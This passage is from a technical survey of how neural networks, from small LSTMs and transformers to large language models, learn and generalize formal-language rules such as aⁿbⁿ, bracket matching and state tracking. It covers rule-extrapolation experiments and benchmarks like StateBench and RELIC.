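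Copying a longer string by matching symbols requires longer matches. A random string of 40 binary symbols contains, on average, fewer than one pair of identical ten-symbol stretches, while a string of 500 contains about 117. A transformer that learned to match ten symbols would rarely go wrong on the short strings but would often find more than one match in the long ones. It could instead look back by a fixed distance equal to the length of the string, but that distance is also new when the string is longer than any in training.

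More recently, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found copying failures at very short lengths in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested a transformer that Lake and Baroni had trained in 2023 on thousands of small invented languages, so that it could learn a new one from examples in its input. Some words stood for coloured discs, and others for operations such as "repeat the previous disc three times". Every operation produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this network with different numbers of repetitions.

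The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times. It also could not learn to output the disc just once, which only requires leaving it unchanged. If the rule called for a number of repeats outside the range of two to eight, the network couldn't copy the answer even when the input already contained the exact question and its answer.

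Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on different mixes of lengths. When they left out rules that produce four discs, the network did not reliably learn such rules afterwards, although it had seen shorter and longer ones. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain this failure, because outputs of five to eight discs also use the fourth position. The network seems to have learned something specific to each length. The experiment used a single small transformer with one training method, so it does not show that larger pretrained models copy in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would easily learn the four-disc rules, but they did not test this.

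### What the training objective rewards

A hand-built LSTM can count exactly, but training finds leaky counters instead. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tests whether the usual training objective favours the exact network over the trained ones on aⁿbⁿ. The exact network has three hidden units and weights of 127 or more, which hold the gates fully open.

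They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one, trained on strings up to n = 21, was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. The cell that did most of the counting dipped slightly below zero near the end. A leaking forget gate would cause an error in this direction, but the role of the other two cells is unclear.

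Under their training distribution, only about one string in 200 billion has n of 73 or more, so fixing this error would barely lower the loss. Matching chance variations in the finite training sample does lower it. If n = 3 appears slightly too often in the sample, a network that predicts it slightly too often has a lower training loss than the exact one.

Regularization, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, is the usual remedy for this kind of overfitting. The two standard penalties are the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2). Both penalize the exact counter for its large weights. Minimum description length, which Lan and colleagues also used in BLISS, instead penalizes the network's size in bits and measures the prediction loss as the length of the encoded data, also in bits. Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, using one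 bit for the sign and 2L + 1 bits for each whole number with L binary digits.

| Weight | L2 penalty | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 bits |
| 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 bits |
| 1,117/50,000 | 0.0005 | 57 bits |

The last weight is the smallest but takes the most bits, because a small number can still encode a lot of detail about the training data.

For each objective, Lan and colleagues compared the lowest values they found near the two networks. The penalties in the table have a strength of 0.1.

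| Objective | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only description length favours the exact counter. The search covered small regions around particular networks, so it does not rule out a different exact network with a good L2 score, or an inexact one with an even shorter description.

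Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages and started from networks that were already exact. Gradient descent moved away from the exact weights on all three languages where they could use it. The damage was slight with no penalty. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the test loss ended 0.1% above the optimum, compared with 2.1% above with the L2 penalty. They tried only one penalty strength for gradient descent, so a weaker penalty might do less harm.

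They used an evolutionary search to minimize description length, as Lan and colleagues had, because a slight change in a weight can make the number of bits jump. The search mutates a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. With the description-length objective, it kept networks that were within about 0.1% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1.

The result for Dyck-2 was less clear. When the search could also change the architecture, it replaced the exact network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. The smaller network took 252 fewer bits to describe, but encoding the training data with it took about 9 more. With roughly 29 times as much data, the exact network would have had the lower total description length. Penalizing description length therefore favours the exact rule only when there is enough data for its better fit to outweigh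 its longer description. The Dyck-2 test also stopped at strings of ten symbols, which can nest at most five deep, so it provides little evidence about deep nesting.

Keeping an exact solution is also easier than finding one, though evolutionary search can do both for simpler languages. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ and binary addition, and could often prove them correct for every input. The same approach failed to find a solution for Dyck-2.

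Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a description-length objective that can be used to train transformers by gradient descent. They proved that, as the limits on the transformer's size grow, the best score on this objective comes within a constant of the shortest description that any comparable scheme allows. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a hand-built solution that generalized well. But standard optimizers starting from random weights did not find such a solution, so a better objective was not enough to make training learn the right rule.

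### Why stack and tape networks remain rare

Stack and tape networks are slow to train. Each memory operation usually depends on the result of the previous one, so hardware cannot process a long string in parallel. A soft stack also updates every cell at every step, so total computation grows with the square of the string's length if the stack is as deep as the string is long.

Each kind of memory also helps mainly with the rules that suit it. With a small tolerance for errors, Lan and colleagues' LSTM with a stack did better than their tape network on aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, but worse on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Lan and colleagues also had to give the tape network all 2,050 of its cells before training, because the size of the tape determined the size of the weight matrices. Training is also unreliable. Delétang and colleagues' tape network solved far fewer tasks on average than in its best runs.

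A standard transformer can use its own output as memory. It writes an intermediate result and attends to it later, much as a machine rereads a tape. Training can still process all the positions of a worked example at once.

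## Testing whether one rule survives when another is broken

Training does not determine how a network continues a prompt that already breaks a rule, so the continuation depends on the network's inductive bias. To compare rule extrapolation across several architectures, Mészáros and colleagues trained networks on languages defined by two rules, gave them prompts that broke one, and measured how often the finished string obeyed the other.

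### Six languages and one prompt

| Language | Rule that the prompts break | Rule that the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | the string starts with b | even number of a's |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | every b comes before every a | even number of a's |
| aⁿbⁿ | every a comes before every b | as many a's as b's |
| Nested brackets | round brackets match and nest | square brackets match and nest |
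| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | a's, then b's, then c's | equal numbers of a's, b's and c's |
| Paired brackets | round brackets pair up | square brackets pair up |

The first two languages are regular, the next two context-free and the last two context-sensitive. In the last one, brackets of different types may cross, as in ([)].

The training strings had up to 256 symbols, but the test prompts were short. For aⁿbⁿ, Mészáros and colleagues used all the strings of eight symbols as prompts and sorted them into legal and broken ones. The network extended each prompt by repeatedly adding the most probable next symbol until it produced an end marker.

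The prompt abbaabbb has three a's and five b's. It has already broken the rule about order, but the counts can still become equal.

| Completion | Total a's and b's | Equal counts? | Order kept within the completion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 and 5 | no | yes |
| aa | 5 and 5 | yes | yes |
| aab | 5 and 6 | no | yes |
| abaa | 6 and 6 | yes | no |

The third column is the main score. The last column tests the broken rule more leniently, by ignoring the prompt. On aⁿbⁿ, every network always passed the lenient test, so the networks differed only in how often they made the counts equal.

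### How the networks scored

Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of strings that obeyed the scored rule, first for legal prompts and then for broken ones. The chance level is what a model that gives every symbol the same probability would score on broken prompts.

| Language | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then an even number of a's | 50 | 93 → 86 | 63 → 59 | 39 → 45 |
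| bⁿa²ᵐ | 50 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 96 | 16 → 7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15 | 100 → 38 | 100 → 30 | 100 → 66 |
| Nested brackets | 13 | 96 → 54 | 70 → 64 | 97 → 98 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3 | 100 → 7 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 19 |
| Paired brackets | 13 | 98 → 100 | 75 → 68 | 100 → 98 |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best at rule extrapolation in general. In their summary, transformers do well on the context-free and context-sensitive languages, while LSTMs and Mamba are better choices for the regular ones.

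The second half of that conclusion is not really about extrapolation, because the transformer already failed on legal prompts. Both regular languages require tracking the parity of the a's, which transformers rarely learn to do. On bⁿa²ᵐ, the transformer failed even the order rule on most legal prompts, although its test loss was 0.039, close to the LSTM's 0.037. The average of 18% and standard deviation of 41 points suggest that one or two runs succeeded and the rest scored zero. Some of the zeros may come from strings that never ended, since the scoring covers only completions with an end marker.

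A fair comparison needs networks that are nearly perfect on legal prompts. The LSTM and the transformer both met this condition on nested brackets. Breaking a rule reduced the LSTM's score to 54% but left the transformer's at 98%, the clearest difference between architectures in the study.

The bracket prompts are easy in one respect, though, because a network could score well on them by ignoring the first symbol. Each prompt begins with a stray closing bracket and an opening square bracket, followed by six correctly matched symbols, as in )[()[](). Without the stray bracket, this would be an ordinary legal prompt that needs only a closing square bracket to complete it.

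That would not work on bⁿa²ᵐ, where each broken prompt is a legal one with an extra a in front. The LSTM must have counted the extra a, because the total number of a's was always even. But only eight strings of eight symbols have the legal form, so the test contains very few different prompts.

The transformer followed the counting rule on only 19% of the aⁿbⁿcⁿ prompts, but this is more impressive than it looks. Each prompt has five symbols, which cannot divide into three equal counts, so the network must always add at least one symbol, and it must usually add the right numbers of at least two different symbols.

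### What simple strategies score on aⁿbⁿ

For aⁿbⁿ, the chance level of 15% is too low a bar. There are 256 strings of eight a's and b's, and five of them can begin or form a legal string. The other 251 fall into three groups:

| Broken prompts | Number | What makes the counts equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts already | 69 | stopping at once |
| More a's than b's | 89 | adding b's |
| More b's than a's | 93 | adding a's |

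A network that always stopped immediately would score 69 out of 251, or 27.5%. Mészáros and colleagues also trained a simple linear model that did exactly this, and Mamba scored only slightly higher, at 30%.

Suppose a network adds b's while there are more a's than b's, and then stops. It would get the first two groups right and score 158 out of 251, or 63%. The transformer scored 66%. Only the third group requires writing an a after a b, a sequence that appears in no training string.

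In the earlier experiment by Reizinger and colleagues, which used the same prompts, the best run scored 62.9%, exactly the score this strategy would give. The match doesn't prove that the networks used this strategy, and the scores varied a lot between runs. But an average of 66% is not evidence that a transformer can restore equal counts by adding a's. Separate scores for the three groups would show whether it can.

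Adding b's until the counts match is still a form of rule extrapolation, though a weaker one than restoring the balance in either direction. It means the network compares the totals correctly even when the symbols are in an order it has never seen.

### Selected scores, few seeds and a chosen split

Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy for each rule, apparently over the course of training. They chose the maximum because small changes in test loss can accompany large changes in behaviour on prompts that break a rule. But using the maximum raises the scores, and finding the best point in training requires testing on those prompts.

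Reizinger and colleagues' result suggests how much such choices might matter. They averaged 44% over 20 seeds, compared with 66% over five seeds here. The later transformer had seven layers instead of five, and most other settings were the same. The extra layers, the selection of the best scores and the small number of seeds could each explain part of the gap. Largely the same group ran both experiments, and there appears to be no independent replication.

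With five seeds, some of the differences between architectures are also uncertain. The xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, scored 44% on aⁿbⁿ with a standard deviation of 25 points. The transformer scored 66% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Mészáros and colleagues tried three learning rates and two optimizers, and the ranking of architectures held up when they compared each architecture at its best settings. Larger transformers did not do meaningfully better on the regular languages. How the networks chose symbols mattered more. When they drew each symbol at random from their predicted probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

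Mészáros and colleagues also acknowledge that a language can be split into rules in more than one way. For example, one could define aⁿbⁿ as the strings of even length whose first half contains only a's and whose second half contains only b's. The prompt ba breaks the rule for the first half. If the model stops there, the counts are equal but the second half contains an a. If it adds bb, the result is babb, whose second half is correct but whose counts are unequal. Which completion passes the test therefore depends on which definition is used.

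### The simpler rule comes first

To see how a transformer learns the two rules, Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability it gave to every eight-symbol string during training on aⁿbⁿ. The probabilities were roughly even at first, then shifted towards strings with every a before every b, whatever their counts. Probability concentrated only later on aaaabbbb, the one string of that length that obeys both rules.

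They attribute this learning order to simplicity. A generator that puts a's before b's needs to track only whether it has written a b yet, while one that also equalizes the counts must keep a running total. An LSTM learned the rules in the same order but learned the second soon after the first. Mamba favoured ordered strings even before training. Each of these plots comes from a single run.

Even if the order rule were no simpler, gradient descent might learn it first because it affects far more of the network's predictions. A training string with 60 b's contains 59 examples of a b following a b, but only one of where to stop.

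### A prior over programs

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal learner should do after a broken prompt. They start from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an explanation p, written K(p), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

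In their version, the weight of each explanation after training on a dataset D is

w(p | D) ∝ 2^(−K(p)) · p(D)

where p(D) is the probability that the explanation gives to the training data. The predicted probability of the next symbol x is then a weighted average over all explanations:

P(x | prompt, D) = Σ w(p | D) · p(x | prompt)

This method differs from Solomonoff's original in two ways. It separates the training data from the prompt, whereas Solomonoff's treats everything the learner has seen as one long sequence. It also requires each explanation to specify what comes next after every possible prompt, including prompts to which it gives zero probability, because otherwise the next symbol after a prompt that breaks a rule would be undefined.

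Suppose two programs agree on every legal prompt, and one is 100 bits long and the other 110. Both give the training data the same probability, so the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. More data never changes this ratio, so the prior determines what happens after a broken prompt.

This makes the theory sensitive to the programming language used to measure length, since changing the language can make one program shorter and another longer. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the effect disappears as data accumulates, because the predictions converge on the truth whatever the initial weights. No such correction happens after a prompt that breaks a rule, so choosing a different language could reverse the theory's prediction.

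Nobody can run the ideal method, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. An undated research note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, proposes a practical test that treats completing aⁿbⁿ as a programming task. A correct program must return a valid completion whenever one exists, but otherwise it may return anything or run forever. The test is to sample many correct programs in a very simple language and check whether shorter ones more often obey at least one of the rules on inputs that have no legal completion. The note gives no results.

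A small example suggests that the answer isn't obvious. This program completes every non-empty legal prompt correctly:

```
while #[a] > #[b]:  write b
stop
```

It is also the strategy that scores 63% on the broken prompts. A program that always restores equal counts needs one more instruction, to write a's while there are more b's than a's. Legal prompts never use that instruction, so a preference for short programs favors leaving it out. This case shows that the shortest program need not fully preserve the remaining rule, though a single case does not refute a general correlation.

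### Is keeping the remaining rule rational?

Mészáros and colleagues chose rule extrapolation because it seems rational, or at least desirable. Their theory justifies the related but different aim of predicting another model's behaviour. They introduce the theory with a story in which someone tampers with a language model's prompt, and an observer who has seen the model's normal output must predict how the model will continue. A good prediction may not be the completion a user would want.

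What a user would want depends on how the prompt came to be broken. Take the prompt aba:

- If the b is a typing error for a, the intended string may be aaabbb. The best completion is then bbb, which leaves the actual string with two a's and four b's.
- If the source has switched to a language that allows any order but still requires equal counts, the best completion is b.
- If the prompt is invalid input to a program, the best response may be to reject it.

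Software engineers often prefer the last option. *ContractEval* (2025), a benchmark for code generation, tests whether programs reject inputs that violate their stated conditions, because accepting such inputs can spread errors without warning. The networks in the rule extrapolation experiments could only add symbols or stop, so they had no way to reject a prompt.

People do not consistently keep the counting rule either. In a pilot study with 14 participants, Mészáros and colleagues showed three examples of aⁿbⁿ and asked for completions of prompts that broke the ordering rule, such as baa and bba. Of the valid answers, 42% made the counts equal, while 62% kept the a's before the b's within the completion. The study is too small for firm conclusions, and three examples may not have been enough to make the counting rule clear.

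A preference for simplicity does not guarantee the intended rule either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. The paper applies this learner to problems that break down into subproblems, with all the working written out in one sequence. If the answer to an inner subproblem equals the final answer throughout training, the shortest rule may be to copy the inner answer, which fails whenever the two answers differ.

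They solve this by hiding the rest of the sequence while the model works on each subproblem, so that it has nothing irrelevant to copy. In their experiments, models that saw the full sequence failed on sequences only modestly longer than those in training, while models that saw one subproblem at a time stayed accurate on much longer ones. Restricting the input led the models to the intended rule without a stronger preference for simplicity.

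### Patterns removed from training

In rule extrapolation, the training data contain no evidence about the right continuation. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) studies a case with indirect evidence but no direct evidence.

Gray trained transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once according to a local rule. In his main example, each cell is 0 or 1, and its new value is the parity (XOR) of its own value and those of its two neighbours. He picked one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and excluded from the training loss every position where it occurred, so the network never received the correct output for it.

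Suppose the missing pattern is 101, whose correct output is 0. The other seven patterns are:

| Cells that differ from 101 | Patterns | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| one | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| two | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| three | 010 | 1 |

A method that predicts from similar examples gets this wrong. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights it gives to patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, where closer patterns weigh at least as much as more distant ones. The vote for 1 is 3w₁ + w₃, and the vote for 0 is 3w₂. Since w₁ is at least as large as w₂, the correct answer, 0, can never win. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including decision trees and Gaussian processes, and all the methods he tested scored 0% on the missing pattern.

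The transformer predicted four successive rows, which gave it another source of information. A wrong output for 101 in the first row leads to wrong values near it in the second, including at positions that count towards the loss. Gray checked that two rows always determine the missing outputs and that one row never does.

The network's predicted probabilities for each row became its input for the next, so training could use an error in a later row to correct the earlier prediction that caused it. Gray compared this method with rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back, and with predicting only one row. The comparison used a wider rule, which depends on five cells and has 32 patterns.

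| Rule and training method | Missing patterns | Average accuracy on them | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 50 passes through the data | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 220 passes | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Wider rule, probabilities fed back | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Wider rule, rounded values fed back | 8 of 32 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Wider rule, one row only | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

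The longer XOR runs covered only the six patterns that every shorter run had failed on. For the wider rule, always guessing the most common missing output would score 62.5%, so networks that predicted a single row did no better than that.

These results refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases only from their similarity to training examples. They do not show that a transformer can fill in a rule without evidence, because the missing output affected the training loss through later rows. When Gray removed this effect, the network failed.

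Success also depended on how much evidence remained. With the wider rule, all ten runs succeeded when Gray removed 14 of the 32 patterns, but none did when he removed 16. XOR is a parity rule, but it covers only three cells here, so success on it has no bearing on transformers' failure to compute parity over strings of growing length.

A second experiment used ordinary next-token training, without feeding probabilities back. The network received numbers produced by two operations in a row, and had to identify both operations and write out the calculation. The seven operations formed 49 ordered pairs. Gray left out one pair at a time, though the network still saw each operation in other pairs. The network averaged 42% accuracy on the missing pairs, compared with 4% for the best similarity-based method. Its accuracy ranged from 9% to 73%, and was lowest for pairs of closely related operations,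 whose similar outputs make them hard to tell apart.

Writing out the intermediate result helped here too. On the four pairs Gray examined in detail, accuracy fell when the network had to name the operations without showing the calculation, in one case from 73% to 29%.

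## Testing large language models on the same rules

Experiments on small transformers suggest where large language models should fail. Large models still fail, but on longer inputs and harder rules than small ones, because they have many more layers and have trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. That training data includes plenty of counting, copying and variable assignment.

### StateBench: four versions of one problem

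StateBench gives a model the starting values of up to 16 variables, then a list of updates, and asks for the final values. For *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the researchers derived one problem in each of the four classes from the same list. Suppose x started at 4 and still holds 4, y holds 9, and the general finite version copies y into x as part of a swap. The other versions replace that step with a different kind of update:

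| Class | Update | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| General finite | `x = y` | the chain of copies that led to x |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | the last constant written to x, plus all later increments |
| Aperiodic | `x = 9` | the last value written to x |
| r-trivial | `x = 4` | any value written to x, since all are the same |

All four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so differences in accuracy come mainly from the kind of update.

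The researchers first trained networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000.

| Network | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no positional encoding | fails just past the training length | fails on longer inputs | not fully learned |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | works to about 10 times the training length | fails on longer inputs | not fully learned |
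| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | fails just past the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | perfect | perfect | works to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone. With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can express every general finite rule at any length, but the solutions it learned all eventually failed as inputs got longer. Sorting its training problems from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference.

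The transformer results conflict with the theory of length generalization. Every r-trivial rule has a C-RASP program, so transformers should extend these rules to longer inputs, even without positional encodings. StateBench's r-trivial problems also look especially easy, because any assignment to a variable contains the answer. The ranking of the encodings is surprising too, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that leaving out positional encodings worked best and that rotary encodings did poorly.

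One possible explanation is that 256 updates are too few, since the theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. The experiments also differ from those that supported the theory. Yang, Veseli and colleagues used one symbol per update and reported their best runs, whereas StateBench's networks had to read variable names and values from ordinary text, and each trained on a fixed amount of data. These results don't show which difference matters most, but they are a reason not to treat a C-RASP program as a guarantee for a particular trained model.

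### Pretrained models and the effect of wording

The second test used models that had trained on general text instead of StateBench problems. The largest were Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion parameters each. They chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%.

All the models did well on r-trivial problems except a transformer with 275 million parameters, which fell to chance on inputs longer than those in its pretraining. On aperiodic problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, and every model became less accurate as inputs grew, even within the lengths it had trained on. All the models performed at chance on general finite problems, regardless of input length.

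Architecture cannot fully explain that last result. Olmo Hybrid contains Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and a much smaller network of that kind learned to solve the same problems when trained on them directly. Training on general text apparently does not teach this skill well enough for a model to use it without further training.

These scores are also generous because they use whichever of six wordings suited each model best. One wording gives spreadsheet instructions such as "Enter 8 in cell A1." Another imitates the RULER benchmark and scatters statements about "special magic numbers" through unrelated prose. On r-trivial problems, small models scored near the maximum with the RULER wording and near chance with the spreadsheet wording, although the updates were identical. The larger models also handled longer inputs in the RULER wording. Researchers who test only one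 wording could therefore mistake a model's difficulty with the text for a failure to follow the rule, or miss a failure that another wording would expose.

### Frontier models

The third test covered four proprietary models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final state, so a guess would almost never be right. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, their accuracy fell as the problems got longer and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. In StateBench, 10,000 tokens contain several hundred updates.

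The StateBench paper calls these reasoning models, meaning that they can write out their reasoning before answering, but it does not report how much reasoning they could do or whether they could run code. A few lines of code can solve any StateBench problem, so the models that failed were almost certainly working without tools.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, do report these conditions. They tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium reasoning effort, and told them not to rely on code. At 512,000 tokens, the models were nearly perfect at finding facts in the text, but they often did no better than naive strategies when they had to track balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles, or orders in a simulated market.

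The limit on written reasoning makes this result hard to interpret. Yen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, so the input was 32 times as long as the reasoning could be. A model that wrote down the position of every ball after every swap would run out of space long before the end of the input. Many of the reasoning models they tested reached the limit, and often scored lower than the base models they came from. The benchmark therefore measures how well models track a state when they can write down only a small part of the process.

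Shorter problems can be easy even for much smaller models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), two open-weight models with 24 and 27 billion parameters solved every chain of 128 reasoning steps. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved 70%, but there were so few trials that the true rate could be from about 48% to 86%. These chains are shorter than the problems on which the frontier models did no better than chance.

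### What pretraining does to retrieval and copying

Looking up and copying text are simpler than tracking swaps, and language models get a lot of practice at both. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether this practice overcomes the limits that C-RASP predicts. In their retrieval tasks, a model reads a string and a query symbol, and returns the symbol next to the query's first or last occurrence. For the string kbambt and the query b, the tasks are:

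| Task | Answer | Has a C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the first b | a | yes |
| Left of the first b | k | yes |
| Right of the last b | t | no |
| Left of the last b | m | no |

Finding the symbol after the last b is equivalent to the flip-flop, because only the most recent occurrence counts. Direction does not affect whether a program exists for this task, or for copying a string forwards or backwards.

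In pretrained models, however, direction mattered a great deal. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. Every model was better at returning the symbol to the right of a given symbol than the one to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. Both differences appeared even when the prompt contained only examples, without words such as "right" or "forward".

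Next-word prediction probably causes this difference, because it rewards a model for finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever followed it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. A pretrained model also has weaker heads that look up the preceding symbol. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, while disabling the other heads had the opposite effect.

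C-RASP did not reliably predict the results of these short tests. The models did poorly at finding the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, even though a C-RASP program exists for that task, but almost perfectly copied strings with repeated symbols, a task with no such program. The predicted weakness appeared on longer text. When the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomized lorem ipsum, mistakes nearly always began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that different tokens follow in different places. Some models then inserted text that was not in the original and never returned to the correct position. This pattern would be less informative if most of the tokens were ambiguous, which is possible in text with such a small vocabulary. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so meaning may help them keep track of their position.

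To separate the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. The gap between left and right largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect at the longer lengths on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program, but fell on the four that don't. Fine-tuning therefore corrected weaknesses left by pretraining, but did not remove the limits that the theory predicts.

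That conclusion is based on one fairly old model, and only on runs whose training loss reached zero. It also may not matter much in practice for a model whose training included very long inputs, since few users would enter longer ones.

### When the prompt contains the rule

A language model may have to follow a rule that it has never seen before, using only a description in its prompt. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, tested this with context-free grammars. Each grammar is a list of rules that replace a symbol either with two other symbols or with a word. For example, take these four rules:

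```
S → A B
B → A B
A → x
B → y
```

Starting from S, the rules generate xy, xxy, xxxy and so on, but not xyx. The model receives a grammar and a string and must decide whether the grammar generates the string.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each kind, and used strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, at 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, and three small open-weight models scored slightly below 50%. Some models were accurate on small grammars, but all were at or below chance as the number of two-symbol rules approached 500. Accuracy also fell quickly as strings got longer, usually between 5 and 15 symbols. The incorrect strings were random sequences of words, so strings that almost followed the rules would probably have been harder to classify.

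Longer strings take more work, which explains part of the decline. A standard method checks each rule against every way of splitting every stretch of the string in two. A string of 5 symbols has 20 such splits, and a string of 50 has 20,825. With 500 two-symbol rules, the number of checks rises from 10,000 to more than 10 million. A careful search can skip most of them, but the working should still be much longer for longer strings.

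Instead, the models' working was longest on strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols, where it used about a tenth of the token limit, and got shorter on longer strings. At about the same point, the GPT-4.1 models stopped trying to derive the string and began to guess from superficial features, such as its length or whether the grammar contained all of its symbols. One small model rejected a string for lacking the symbol t27, which was not in the grammar either. The rejection was correct, so scoring only the answers would have counted it as a success.

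Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify these strategies, and its classifications matched human judgements on 83% of a sample of 62. They could not read the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but used their token counts to infer a similar shift to guessing. Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers did not help, although training on full derivations might.

RELIC's results are from April and May 2025, so they don't measure current models. o3 also scored highest on a related benchmark, *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), with an average accuracy of 0.278. Most models did much worse on its context-sensitive tasks than on its context-free ones. The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor predictor of how difficult a rule is for small transformers that answer in one pass, but it may be a better one for models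 that write out their working, because higher levels generally require more work.

### What written steps change

A transformer can write intermediate results and reread them. These results are called its chain of thought, or its scratchpad if they have a set format. The model can track a state by writing it down after every symbol. Each new state then depends only on the previous one and the next symbol, much as in a recurrent network.

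In principle, this lets a transformer carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, point out that the model still has to find the right information in a growing text, which creates two difficulties:

- **Finding the next input symbol.** After writing the 40th state, the model must read the 41st symbol. If the string contains only 0s and 1s, the symbols themselves do not reveal which one is next. This is the same problem as copying a string with repeated symbols.
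- **Finding the latest value.** If the state has many parts, the model records only the part that changes. To learn a variable's current value, it must then find the last of many entries for that variable, which is the flip-flop problem.

Neither task has a C-RASP program. Kraus and colleagues prove that any problem a C-RASP program solves by generating a chain of thought from a fixed set of symbols is in TC⁰. Transformers that answer directly have the same limit. So although a chain of thought greatly increases what a transformer can express, it does not extend the theory's guarantee of length generalization to harder problems, such as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five items.

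A better format can avoid the first difficulty. Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, or "signpost", next to each input symbol and use the same labels in the working, so the model can find its place by matching them. Zhou and colleagues used the same idea with their addition networks, putting matching letters beside corresponding digits. Longer inputs need more labels, but any real model has a maximum input length, so a finite supply is enough in practice.

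To avoid the second difficulty, the model records changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the model writes to it four times:

| Values written | Number of 1s and 0s | Changes recorded | Rises minus falls | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 and 2 | 0→1, 1→0, 0→1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 | 0→1, 1→0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts of written values are the same in both rows, so they cannot show which value came last, but the counts of changes can. A transformer that uses both signposts and records of changes can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the theory predicts will extend to longer inputs. The length of the working grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

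Parity needs no signposts because the model only has to compare two counts, not locate a particular symbol. For the string 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string, and the last word is the answer.

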